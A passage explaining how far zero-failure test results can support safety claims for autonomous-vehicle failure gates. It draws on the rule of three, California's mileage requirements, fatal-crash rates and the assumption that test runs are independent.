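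The limit is also weak evidence of how well the gate catches failures. If only 20 of the 1,000 runs would have failed and the gate caught all 20, the relevant sample is 20, and the engineer can conclude only that the gate catches at least 86% of failures. If the policy never failed, even a gate that never raised an alarm would have no missed failures.

California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a company can move a light vehicle to the next, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the same arithmetic, 50,000 miles without a failure would show only that failures happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles.

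American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that its rate is lower. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, this would take about 75 weeks. Consumer Watchdog quotes the research institute RAND as putting the distance needed at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions. Interventions are much more common, so an operator can measure their rate within weeks, but that rate measures safety only if someone has also counted the failures that raised no alarm.

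The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent and that the conditions stay the same. As with calibration runs, a thousand runs from one sunny weekend provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent runs. A software update or a new threshold may also change the rate, so engineers can't simply add earlier runs to the new total. Replaying old recordings through the new gate recovers some of the evidence from those runs, but only for situations the fleet has already encountered.
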